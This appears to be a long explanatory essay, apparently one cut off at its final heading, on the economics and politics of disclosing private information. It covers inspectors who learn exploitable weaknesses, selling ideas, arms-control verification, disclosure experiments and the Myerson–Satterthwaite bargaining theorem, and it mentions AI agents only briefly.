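A receiver may use what it learns not only to offer the least the sender would accept, but also to take or damage something the sender already has. Japan would have risked this in 1904 by explaining its war plan to Russia. A receiver might promise beforehand not to misuse the information, because the promise could persuade the sender to share it. But the sender has no reason to believe the promise if nobody can enforce it and the receiver would benefit from breaking it once it has the information.

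### Inspectors who learn too much

DiGiovanni and Clifton add this danger to the territory dispute. State 2 now has a weak point at one of two sites, and state 1 thinks each site is equally likely. State 1 can make a sneak attack on either site, whether or not the two states go to war over the territory. Suppose that if state 1 attacks the weak site, it gains 0.05 and state 2 loses 0.1, while if it attacks the other site, it loses 0.1 and state 2 loses nothing.

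If state 1 has to guess which site is vulnerable, its expected payoff from attacking is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.025, so it does not attack. But state 2 can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also find the vulnerable site. State 1 then attacks, because it is certain to gain 0.05.

| | Stays silent | Admits inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state 2 | Accepts 0.2 | Accepts 0.2 and loses 0.1 in the attack, leaving 0.1 |
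| Strong state 2 | Fights and expects 0.6 | Accepts 0.6 and loses 0.1 in the attack, leaving 0.5 |

Without the weak point, a strong state 2 was indifferent between silence and proof, so one equilibrium had disclosure and another had war. With it, only the war equilibrium remains. Even if state 1 assumes that every silent opponent is weak, a strong state 2 can still fight and expect 0.6, so scepticism cannot force it to disclose.

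Inspectors can do harm even if they aren't certain that a site is vulnerable. If state 1 believes after the inspection that a site is vulnerable with probability r, state 1 attacks when 0.05r > 0.1(1 − r), which means r is above two thirds. State 2 could safely admit inspectors if their findings would make state 1 60% sure, but not 70% sure.

### What a promise is worth to the receiver

State 1 is also worse off because it cannot commit. If it could commit to offering a proven strong opponent 0.6 and not exploiting the weak point, it would avoid the war and raise its average payoff from 0.44 to 0.56, minus a tiny extra share to make disclosure worthwhile. But after the inspection, attacking would raise its payoff against a strong opponent from 0.4 to 0.45. State 2 expects the attack, so it keeps the inspectors out.

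Promising compensation for the attack would not solve the problem either. An offer of 0.7 would leave a strong state 2 with 0.6 after the attack and state 1 with 0.35, more than the 0.2 state 1 expects from war. But once state 1 has seen the proof, it has no reason to offer more than 0.6, since state 2 will suffer the attack whether it accepts or fights. State 1 would therefore have to bind itself to this promise too. It would also gain less from the promise, averaging 0.53, because the attack hurts state 2 more than it helps state 1. Conditional disclosure would require state 1 to commit both to the settlement and to not attacking.

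In some settings, a receiver gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will respond to disclosures. Hart, Kremer and Perry prove this for a class of disclosure problems in *Evidence Games* (2017). Suppose an employer wants to pay each job candidate what they are worth, while candidates want as much as possible. Half of the candidates have no test result and are worth $50,000, a quarter have a good result and are worth $80,000, and a quarter have a bad result and are worth $20,000. Candidates can hide a result but cannot fake one.

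Candidates with good results show them and get $80,000. Those with bad results stay silent, so the employer pays every silent candidate $40,000, the group's average worth. The employer would like to identify the candidates with bad results and pay them less, but they will reveal their results only if it promises them at least as much as it pays silent candidates. If the employer's loss is the square of each over- or underpayment, the best pay scale it could commit to still gives $40,000 to both the candidates with bad results and the other silent candidates, the same as it pays without a commitment.

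The employer decides only how much to pay, and all candidates want more. State 1 also decides whether and where to attack, and different types of state 2 prefer different decisions, since an attack on one site harms only a state whose weak point is there. If state 2 had no weak point, a tiny bonus for honesty would lead a strong state to disclose, and state 1 would average 0.56 without promising anything. The weak point prevents this because the bonus is too small to make up for losing 0.1 in an attack.

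### Information that comes in a bundle

State 2 would be safe if inspectors could establish its strength and nothing else. State 1 would offer 0.6 and still have no reason to attack. The settlement depends only on strength, so state 1 would not need to know about the weak point, and state 2 could not improve its share by lying about it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point to a similar case in the work of Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues. A firm has a secret technology that gives it an advantage over competitors. Because it does not want to reveal the technology, other private information also stays hidden, and the outcome is inefficient. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI agents could face the same problem. To prove one fact about itself, an agent might have to share its source code or all the parameters of its neural network. Unless the network had cleanly separated parts, sharing them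 could also reveal how to exploit the agent.

### Selling an idea

Ideas are especially hard to disclose safely, because explaining an idea well enough to prove its value may mean giving it away. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes this as a paradox. A buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". The owner could keep the idea and use it alone, but others might make better use of it. Buyers could also pay what similar information had been worth in the past, much as they pay a silent seller a price based on average quality. They would then buy some of the wrong information and miss some of the right information.

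Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep property rights over the use of what they revealed. But he thought the law could protect ideas only in part, because using an idea tends to reveal it, employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to say where one idea ends and a similar one begins. He also recognised that weak protection has an advantage. Once an idea exists, sharing it costs very little, so it is most useful when everyone can have it for free. But inventors then have little incentive to produce new ideas.

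*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the paradox as a simple case of hold-up, in which one party takes a step it cannot undo and the other then refuses to pay for it. An inventor has an idea that would be worth more with an investor's help. The inventor can reveal all or part of the idea, and the investor can then pay or use what it learned without paying, which economists call expropriation.

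Suppose an inventor has an idea that would be worth $800,000 with an investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the investor paid $600,000 for the idea, each side would gain $200,000. But once the inventor has explained it, the investor gets $800,000 by not paying and $200,000 by paying. Revealing half the idea would not help, because the investor would take that half, worth $400,000, and leave the inventor with a remainder worth $200,000. So the inventor reveals nothing, and neither side gains the $200,000.

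Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors determine their longitude. After Harrison revealed the invention, officials repeatedly changed the conditions for his reward, and he received it only after decades of dispute and George III's intervention.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes an American agent who wants to sell a list of agents' names to the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB will not pay before checking the names, and it has no reason to pay afterwards. Schlegel and Sun stress that people cannot choose to forget, so a buyer who checks the list and declines to buy it still knows the names. Like Stephenson and colleagues, they propose letting AI agents inspect such information inside sealed hardware that deletes it if there is no sale.

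Confidentiality agreements are the usual legal remedy, but Stephenson and colleagues describe them as expensive and unreliable to enforce. The inventor has to discover the misuse, gather evidence and prove the harm in court, and could in principle have to monitor everything the buyer does with the idea. The buyer also risks liability for misusing an idea that turns out to be worth little. Sellers often waive their confidentiality rights, which Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers*, explain as a way to attract buyers who do not know how good the idea is.

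Anton and Yao (1994), in *Expropriation and Inventions*, find that an inventor with little money and no legal protection can still expect a sizable share of the invention's value, even if it is easy to copy. The inventor can negotiate a contract before revealing the invention, with payment depending on how it turns out, or reveal it first and then negotiate.

An inventor who has told one company about an invention can gain bargaining power by threatening to tell its competitor. Suppose the invention would earn the company $1 million if the competitor didn't have it, but only $300,000 if the competitor did. The company would lose $700,000 if the inventor told the competitor, so it has reason to pay the inventor not to. The model of Stephenson and colleagues has only one buyer, so the inventor cannot make this threat.

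A seller can also disclose part of an idea to sell the rest. In *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002), the buyer can use the disclosed part without paying, but that part signals the value of what the seller has kept back, which the buyer then pays for. For example, a chemist with a ten-step process might reveal three steps. Someone who knew only those three would have nothing left to sell after revealing them, so a buyer has some reason to believe that the chemist knows more. This works only if the idea can be divided and the buyer can't work out the rest from the part revealed.

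The danger of expropriation still seems to prevent some deals. Dushnitsky and Shaver, cited by Stephenson and colleagues, studied 1,600 start-ups seeking funding. They found that many relationships with investors never formed and suggested that fear of imitation was one reason. Anton and Yao (2004) explain why firms are likely to rely more on secrecy for their more important inventions.

### Arms inspections

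Governments face the same difficulty when they try to limit weapons by treaty. Rivals could save money and preserve the balance of power by agreeing to spend less on arms, but they seldom do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can prove that it is not arming by giving inspectors enough access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the same access may also reveal how to attack the state.

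In a model of arms control, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Inspections must detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much else that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than honour the treaty.

Suppose a secret attempt to arm costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the other side can react. Success is worth 2 to the state, so the attempt has an expected gain of 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. The state loses the benefits of the treaty, worth 0.5 to it, if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become visible. It also loses them if the attempt fails and inspectors detect it. If inspectors detect a failed attempt with probability τ, and we ignore delays, the state honours the treaty when

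(0.2 + 0.8τ) × 0.5 ≥ 0.3.

Inspectors therefore need to detect at least half of failed attempts. If inspections that thorough would also show the other side how to win a war with few losses, no treaty can satisfy both states.

If inspections revealed only cheating, the states could always agree on a treaty, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would immediately notice an attempt to arm and could react as well as it could have without a treaty. In the meantime, both sides would avoid an arms race.

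The danger depends on what else inspectors would see. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so checking whether a country is producing nuclear material can be done without revealing many other secrets. Checking whether it is turning that material into bombs could mean visiting many military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear agreement with Iran provided for closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases.

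#### Iraq

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman rely on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, who pointed to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would threaten the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the common explanation that Iraq wanted Iran to think it might have weapons of mass destruction.

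Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. They reasoned like buyers who assume that a silent seller has a bad product, but the inference failed because Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence for Iraq's fears is stronger than the evidence for this conclusion, which assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the US government, which was also trying to remove Saddam.

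#### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the major powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and reporters could monitor compliance without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. France insisted on inspections for any agreement on land or air forces, and Britain refused.

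In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. One concern was that France would learn how little Britain could do to honour its promise to defend France against Germany. Disclosure can therefore harm the discloser even when the receiver is a partner with no wish to attack, because the partner may change its plans.

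During the Cold War, better satellites made some agreements possible without inspectors. Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but later ones succeeded once each side could count the other's missiles from space. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they were smaller and moved on launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because inspections would expose secrets such as stealth technology.

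The United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement in 1987, after the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant. The United States had also found a way to verify compliance by using a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had by then concluded that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

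Another option is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides must trust the inspector to report cheating and to keep everything else secret. The inspectors the CIA infiltrated in Iraq worked for the United Nations, so using a neutral organisation does not guarantee secrecy.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows that the problem arose in some very large arms races, but not how much of the spending it caused. Other things also affect whether rivals reach agreements. According to a summary by the New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that political uncertainty within a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

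### Weapons that depend on secrecy

Sometimes a state cannot prove its strength without revealing a weakness, because the strength depends on secrecy. Fearon left this problem open. Coe and Vaynman note that Branislav Slantchev and David Lindsey later showed that a state may hide its strength, even if hiding it leads to war, because an opponent that knew about it could take effective countermeasures.

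*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of using cyberattacks to disable an enemy's missiles. Unlike a new tank, such an attack can stop working once the enemy learns about the software flaw it relies on, because the enemy can repair the flaw. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret so that the Soviet Union would not make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States needed years to recover some of its ability to track them.

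A state that keeps a military capability secret cannot use it to deter anyone. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that revealing one can be worthwhile in a long peacetime rivalry, although most earlier research found little incentive to do so. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could develop a replacement and doubts that its rival will respond effectively.

Green and Long's 2017 article gives one example of concealment and one of disclosure. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme from the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet military communications. The United States apparently kept it secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted their radio messages, which exposed Soviet lies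 about the incident. The United States had other ways to collect intelligence, and changing communications would have been expensive for the Soviet air defence forces. Green and Long also find support for their argument in the history of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, though one rivalry cannot show how often other states make the same choice.

In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) points out that a state can reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. A navy might show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Green and Long describe a similar American effort in the 1980s to let the Soviet Union know that stealth aircraft worked while misleading it about the technology. In 1988, the CIA concluded that knowing about stealth had helped the Soviet Union anticipate future threats, but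 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had developed a system to counter them.

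## How much people and firms disclose

A company that publishes no forecast may have nothing to publish, may want to keep its plans from competitors, or may be hiding bad news, and outsiders can rarely tell which. Laboratory experiments can rule out most of these reasons by letting senders prove what they know at no cost, telling receivers that the sender has the information, and limiting receivers to guessing what it is. Unraveling should then lead senders to disclose nearly everything.

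### Receivers who trust silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game and found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They also asked the players what they expected of each other. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would react, and the senders' expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the senders were mostly responding sensibly to receivers who trusted them too much.

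How much silence can such trust explain? Return to the sellers whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose that a share h of buyers are naive. They take silence at face value and pay a silent seller the average quality, 0.5. The other buyers reason correctly and pay t/2, where t is the quality below which sellers hide. A seller of quality t must do equally well either way, so

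t = 0.5h + (1 − h)t/2,

which gives t = h/(1 + h). If half of buyers are naive, the worst third of sellers stay silent. If a tenth are naive, only sellers below 0.09 do. In Dye's model, where some sellers have no evidence, it took just 1% of ignorant sellers to protect the same group. Naive buyers therefore have to be fairly common to explain much silence. In both models only below-average sellers hide, so an outsider cannot tell the explanations apart by looking at who stays silent.

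Experience helps receivers somewhat. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2015) found in *An experimental investigation of communication with evidence* that receivers in some games grew more sceptical of vague messages over time. But outside the laboratory, receivers rarely find out what was withheld. A shopper who buys an unlabelled product, for example, may never learn what the label would have shown.

Some receivers seem able to be sceptical but prefer not to be. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) compared games about neutral facts with games about facts that mattered to the receiver's self-image. Compared with the neutral games, receivers were much less sceptical when scepticism led to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, and no more sceptical when it led to a flattering one. The games required the same reasoning, so poor reasoning alone cannot explain the difference.

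Good news from another source can lead senders to disclose even less. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public signal related to what the sender knew. When the signal was favourable, receivers guessed higher when the sender stayed silent, and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, because it swayed receivers but was too noisy to replace the sender's proof.

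### Which senders hold back

Hagenbach and colleagues' theorem about cycles implies that receivers should find silence harder to interpret when there is no worst-case type to assume. Hagenbach and Perez (2018) tested this in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, using games in which senders could disclose fully or partly. Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and sent vague messages otherwise. When the senders' incentives formed a cycle, receivers did worse and senders did better. Receivers who look for a worst case would do worse in these games, but naivety alone would not predict that result.

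Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) studied workers who could pay to reveal their productivity to employers. Unraveling was common but less so than the theory predicted. Some workers, especially those with low productivity, failed to reveal when they should have.

This pattern fits level-k reasoning, in which each person assumes that others reason one step less than they do. In the earlier example with five qualities, a seller of quality 5 can see at once that it benefits from proving its quality, but a seller of quality 2 must reason through several steps to reach the same conclusion.

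The working paper *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* compares level-k reasoning with two other explanations, that people make random mistakes and that they dislike inequality. All three predict too little disclosure, though inequality aversion does so less clearly, so finding too little disclosure does not by itself show which explanation is right. Workers revealed even less when the experimenters described the private information as health information, so some people may dislike disclosing certain facts even when it would pay.

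### Proof, talk and commitment

In theory, letting senders commit in advance makes them reveal less if they can only prove facts or stay silent, and more if they can lie. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested both predictions in one experiment with 384 undergraduates.

A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a plan for what to report for each colour, and the receiver could see this plan. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly change the plan, but the computer followed the original one with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the group. In half the groups, senders could report any colour. In the others, they could only report the true colour or stay silent.

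One third of the balls are red, and the sender wins if the receiver guesses red. If the plan is binding and senders cannot lie, the best plan is to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones, and to prove that the rest are blue. When the sender is silent, the ball is then equally likely to be red or blue, which is just enough for the receiver to guess red. The sender wins two thirds of the time, compared with one third under full disclosure. But a sender who could change the plan after seeing a red ball would prove that it was red, and unraveling would follow.

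If senders can lie, the best plan they can commit to is like the prosecutor's, in which they report "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. Without commitment, their reports are cheap talk and convey no information.

The table shows how much information senders conveyed, measured by the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guesses of an ideal receiver who draws the right conclusions. A value of 1 means senders revealed everything, and 0 means they revealed nothing.

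| | Plan binding 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders cannot lie: predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Senders cannot lie: observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Senders can lie: predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Senders can lie: observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Commitment had opposite effects under the two rules, as the theory predicts. The same pattern appears within each group when senders changed their plans. When the original plan was binding 80% of the time, senders who could not lie raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.99 after they saw the ball, while senders who could lie lowered it from 0.43 to 0.02. Senders planned to hide good news because they expected to gain from it. Cost and ignorance cannot explain the choice, since proof was free and receivers knew that the sender had seen the ball.

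The effects were smaller than predicted, though, especially among senders who could not lie. With a fully binding plan, senders should have revealed the same amount whether or not they could lie, but the correlations were 0.77 for those who could not and 0.34 for those who could. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders chose plans that would have been best if they could not commit. They therefore revealed too much when they could not lie and too little when they could.

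Receivers' mistakes do not enter this measure directly, but they can affect what senders choose to reveal. Real receivers became gradually more willing to guess red as the evidence for it improved, rather than switching from blue to red at exactly even odds. Against such receivers, the most profitable plan under either rule reveals more than the theoretical one. This could explain some of the extra information revealed by senders who could not lie, but not why those who could lie revealed too little.

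### Choosing what to show

Senders often have more evidence than they can present. A newspaper has limited space, and a defence lawyer decides which evidence to put before a court. In Milgrom's model, a salesman in this position reports the most favourable facts. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 undergraduates that compared this selection with concealment, in which the sender shows less than they could.

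The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow, each equally likely, and saw some balls drawn from it. In a red urn, 45% of balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D, and a yellow urn had these proportions reversed. The sender could show at most one ball in some versions and at most three in others, and the number drawn was either equal to that limit, 10, or 50. Receivers knew both the limit and the number drawn. They estimated how likely the urn was to be red, and senders earned more when that estimate was higher.

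Suppose a sender has one ball and shows an A. The chance that the urn is red is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn yields at least one A with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, which is above 99%. If every sender shows their best ball, an A should therefore leave the receiver barely above 50%. Receivers' average answer did fall, but only from 82% to 64%. They understood that senders with more balls could be choosier, but did not allow for it enough. (Not every sender showed their best ball, so an A was worth slightly more than the theory implies.)

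Senders hid evidence mainly when they had nothing better to show. Those with only one or three balls showed about two thirds of them. If they had hidden only Ds, which deprives receivers of no information because they can treat a missing ball as a D, they would have shown at least 73%. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, senders showed nearly as many as the rules allowed. The table shows how strongly the colour of the urn correlated with what receivers could have concluded from the senders' choices, and then with what they did conclude.

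| Balls the sender can show, and has | Predicted | Conveyed by senders | Absorbed by receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Having more balls to choose from does not always make a sender's disclosure less informative. A sender with 10 balls who shows only Bs and Cs reveals that there were few As, which is strong evidence that the urn is yellow. Senders with 50 balls rarely show only Bs and Cs.

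Senders with 50 balls conveyed much more than the theory predicts because a minority, whom Farina and colleagues call deception-averse, were reluctant to mislead. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst when it was yellow. When senders could show three balls out of 50, 17% were deception-averse. They earned 51 points a round on average, while those who behaved roughly as the theory predicts earned 65.

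Earlier disclosure experiments could not have found senders disclosing more than predicted, because theory already predicted full disclosure. Farina and colleagues suggest this is one reason people seem to share too little in experiments where they can prove what they say, and too much in experiments with cheap talk, where they can't. Language models also vary. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), seven of ten models disclosed more after a check confirmed a claim that the hardware was sealed, and three disclosed less.

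Receivers made mistakes of similar size about hidden and selected evidence. When senders could have shown everything but showed nothing, receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points. When senders had chosen what to show from a larger set, receivers overestimated it by about 5 to 12 points. Selection did more harm overall because receivers encountered it in almost every round. Both errors fit a model in which some receivers take what they see at face value and infer nothing from what they don't see.

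Forcing senders with one ball to disclose would have helped little, according to a simulation by Farina and colleagues. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before, and rose to 0.34 if complete evidence made their answers more accurate on average. The rule would stop senders from hiding bad evidence, but it would also force a sender with a yellow urn who dislikes deceiving to show a misleading A. Letting senders show more of their evidence should help more, unless receivers lack the attention to take it in.

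### Products, films and schools

Real markets give a better idea of how much disclosure occurs, but its causes are harder to separate there. In 2000, Alan Mathios compared sales of salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the United States. Low-fat dressings already carried labels, but most fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share after labels became compulsory.

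The loss of sales suggests that many shoppers had not assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings. If they had, they would have learned nothing worse from the labels. The loss cannot show whether they trusted the unlabelled products or never thought about fat until they saw the figure on the bottle. Farina and colleagues cite this study, along with work by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie on restaurant hygiene cards, as field evidence of excessive concealment.

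Compulsory disclosure can also change what people do, which complicates comparisons of this kind. Farina and colleagues cite research on published report cards for heart surgery. The report cards led hospitals and surgeons to avoid high-risk patients, and sicker patients ended up worse off.

Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first. Cost is unlikely to be the reason, since showing a finished film to critics is cheap. In 2012, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that such films earned 10% to 30% more at the American box office than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance. This suggests that audiences were naive, since they would have stayed away if they had treated the missing reviews as bad news. But studios choose which films to withhold from critics, and they may pick those that would have sold well anyway for reasons that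 measures of quality miss.

Audience naivety cannot explain why the best senders stay silent. Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith reported in 2015 that top business schools were the least likely to advertise their rankings on their websites, and middle-ranked schools the most likely. This is an example of countersignalling. A middling school needs the ranking to distinguish itself from worse ones, while a famous school can rely on what applicants already know and may look insecure if it boasts. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) also reports evidence of countersignalling. When good senders countersignal, a receiver who assumes the worst about every silent sender will make mistakes too.

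### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid disclosure by never learning the information. *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal data?* (2017) compares rules about disclosing personal information, such as health data. In theory, everyone should collect it if they can keep it private, and nobody should if they must disclose it. In the experiment, people collected it more often when they could keep it private than when they had to disclose it, and those with imperfect privacy behaved much like those with perfect privacy. A duty to disclose can therefore reduce how much information people collect, and a researcher who counted only withheld results would miss this effect.

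Ignorance can be useful even when there is nothing to disclose. Suppose Ann and Bob are considering a joint project, and Ann can look up which of two equally likely situations they are in. If Bob takes part, Ann gets 4 by cooperating and 1 by cheating in the first situation, and 2 by cooperating and 3 by cheating in the second. Bob gets 3 if Ann cooperates and loses 3 if she cheats. If Bob stays out, each gets 1.

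If Ann looks, she will cheat in the second situation, so Bob expects 0 and stays out. If Bob can see that she has not looked, he knows she expects 3 from cooperating and 2 from cheating, so he takes part. Ann then gets 3 on average instead of 1.

*Strategic commitment to forgo information* (2025) tests whether people recognise that turning down free information can make others more cooperative. Pairs of participants faced two possible games, and each participant chose whether to learn, for free, which one they would play. The other player heard about this choice before the game began. Participants did recognise the effect, and they tended to turn down the information in a way that fits rational behaviour. People who refuse free information are therefore not necessarily confused or afraid of bad news.

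### Fighting in the laboratory

Political scientists have fewer experiments to draw on. In 2017, Kai Quek reported laboratory tests of Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and the inability to make binding promises. Fighting became much more common when power was about to shift and the side gaining power could not commit to restraint. Adding private information to this situation made no significant difference.

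This is evidence that broken promises can matter more than private information, but not that private information is harmless. A coming shift in power already gives the declining side a strong reason to fight, so uncertainty may add little. The territory dispute involved no such shift, and private information was the only cause of war there.

### Naive receivers or self-interested senders?

The ball experiment gives a rough idea of how much information is lost to senders' incentive to select and how much to receivers' mistakes. Three balls drawn at random would give a correlation of about 0.69 with the colour of the urn. If self-interested senders chose the best three of 50 and receivers interpreted them correctly, the correlation would fall by 0.47, to 0.22. Actual senders were more honest, and the balls they chose conveyed enough information for a correlation of 0.39, but receivers' mistakes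 reduced it by 0.24, to 0.15.

When senders had only three balls, self-interest should not have caused any loss of information, because unraveling would have brought out all the evidence. Receivers' mistakes lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.59. Naivety therefore matters most, relative to incentives, when a sender can prove everything, while incentives matter more when the sender can choose from many favourable facts. This split between naivety and incentives is approximate, because correlations are not additive and different people took part in each version.

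The two causes also depend on each other. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders had an incentive to hide bad news because receivers trusted senders who stayed silent. More sceptical receivers would have removed much of that incentive. The causes are also hard to separate in the cost estimates from company forecasts, which assume that investors interpret silence correctly. If some investors are naive, the estimates will count the extra profit from staying silent as a cost of disclosure.

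Students playing for about $30 may also not represent companies with lawyers or governments with intelligence services. More importantly, receivers in the ball experiments could only guess. They could not copy the sender's invention or attack the sender's weak point, so the results don't measure how much information people would hide for fear of exploitation.

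## Disclosure conditional on an agreement

Once a receiver has bound itself to fair terms, it can't exploit what it learns, so a sender that feared an attack, or expected the receiver to keep all the gains, could disclose safely. But binding terms don't stop agents from lying about what they know. If agents can't prove their claims, the temptation to lie can block a deal that would benefit both sides, even when courts enforce every contract perfectly.

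### A sale that contracts cannot rescue

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves the best-known result of this kind. A seller owns an object worth c to them and v to a buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each trader knows only their own. Efficiency requires a sale whenever v is above c. The result covers any bargaining procedure in which neither trader expects to lose by taking part and no outsider contributes money.

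By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider procedures that reward honest reports. Economists call such procedures incentive compatible, meaning that no type gains by pretending to be another.

Suppose an incentive compatible procedure always led to an efficient outcome. A buyer with a value of 0.7 would then buy from 70% of sellers. A buyer with a value of 0.8 could claim a value of 0.7, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain 0.1 more from each purchase than that buyer does. To keep this buyer honest, the procedure must give them at least 0.07 more than it gives the buyer with a value of 0.7. Adding up such steps from zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives a seller with value c at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6.

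The two traders therefore need 1/3 between them. Efficient trade creates only half of that. A sale is worthwhile half the time, and the buyer's value then exceeds the seller's by 1/3 on average, so the average gain is 1/6. No procedure can pay the traders more than their trade creates, so none is both incentive compatible and efficient. An outsider would have to add at least 1/6 per pair of traders. In general, if F₁ and F₂ give the chances that the seller's and the buyer's values lie below a given figure, the missing amount is

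∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

taken over the range where the two sets of possible values overlap.

Without a subsidy, even the best procedure misses some worthwhile sales. In one version, studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, both traders name a price, and the object changes hands at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer who values it at v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have gained them 0.2 in total. Traders complete 56% of worthwhile sales but get 84% of the possible gains, because the sales they miss are the less valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average.

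The theorem requires values that can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads them to trade whenever the buyer values the object more. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not they own the object. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops this assumption and finds that efficient trade is sometimes possible.

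If both traders can prove their values and have bound themselves to trade at the midpoint whenever v is above c, they complete every worthwhile sale and split the gains equally. Without proof, this rule is not incentive compatible. A buyer with a value of 0.9 expects a gain of about 0.20 from reporting it truthfully, but 0.27 from claiming a value of 0.6. If the rule applies only to proven values, the buyer cannot make that false claim.

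The order of events matters, though, because a buyer who proved a value of 0.9 to a seller still free to set the price would have to pay 0.9. The buyer therefore wants the seller to commit before seeing the proof, and a seller with something to prove wants the buyer to commit before seeing the seller's proof. Each could make their commitment conditional on the other's, if such commitments can be made to work.

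### Commitments that depend on each other

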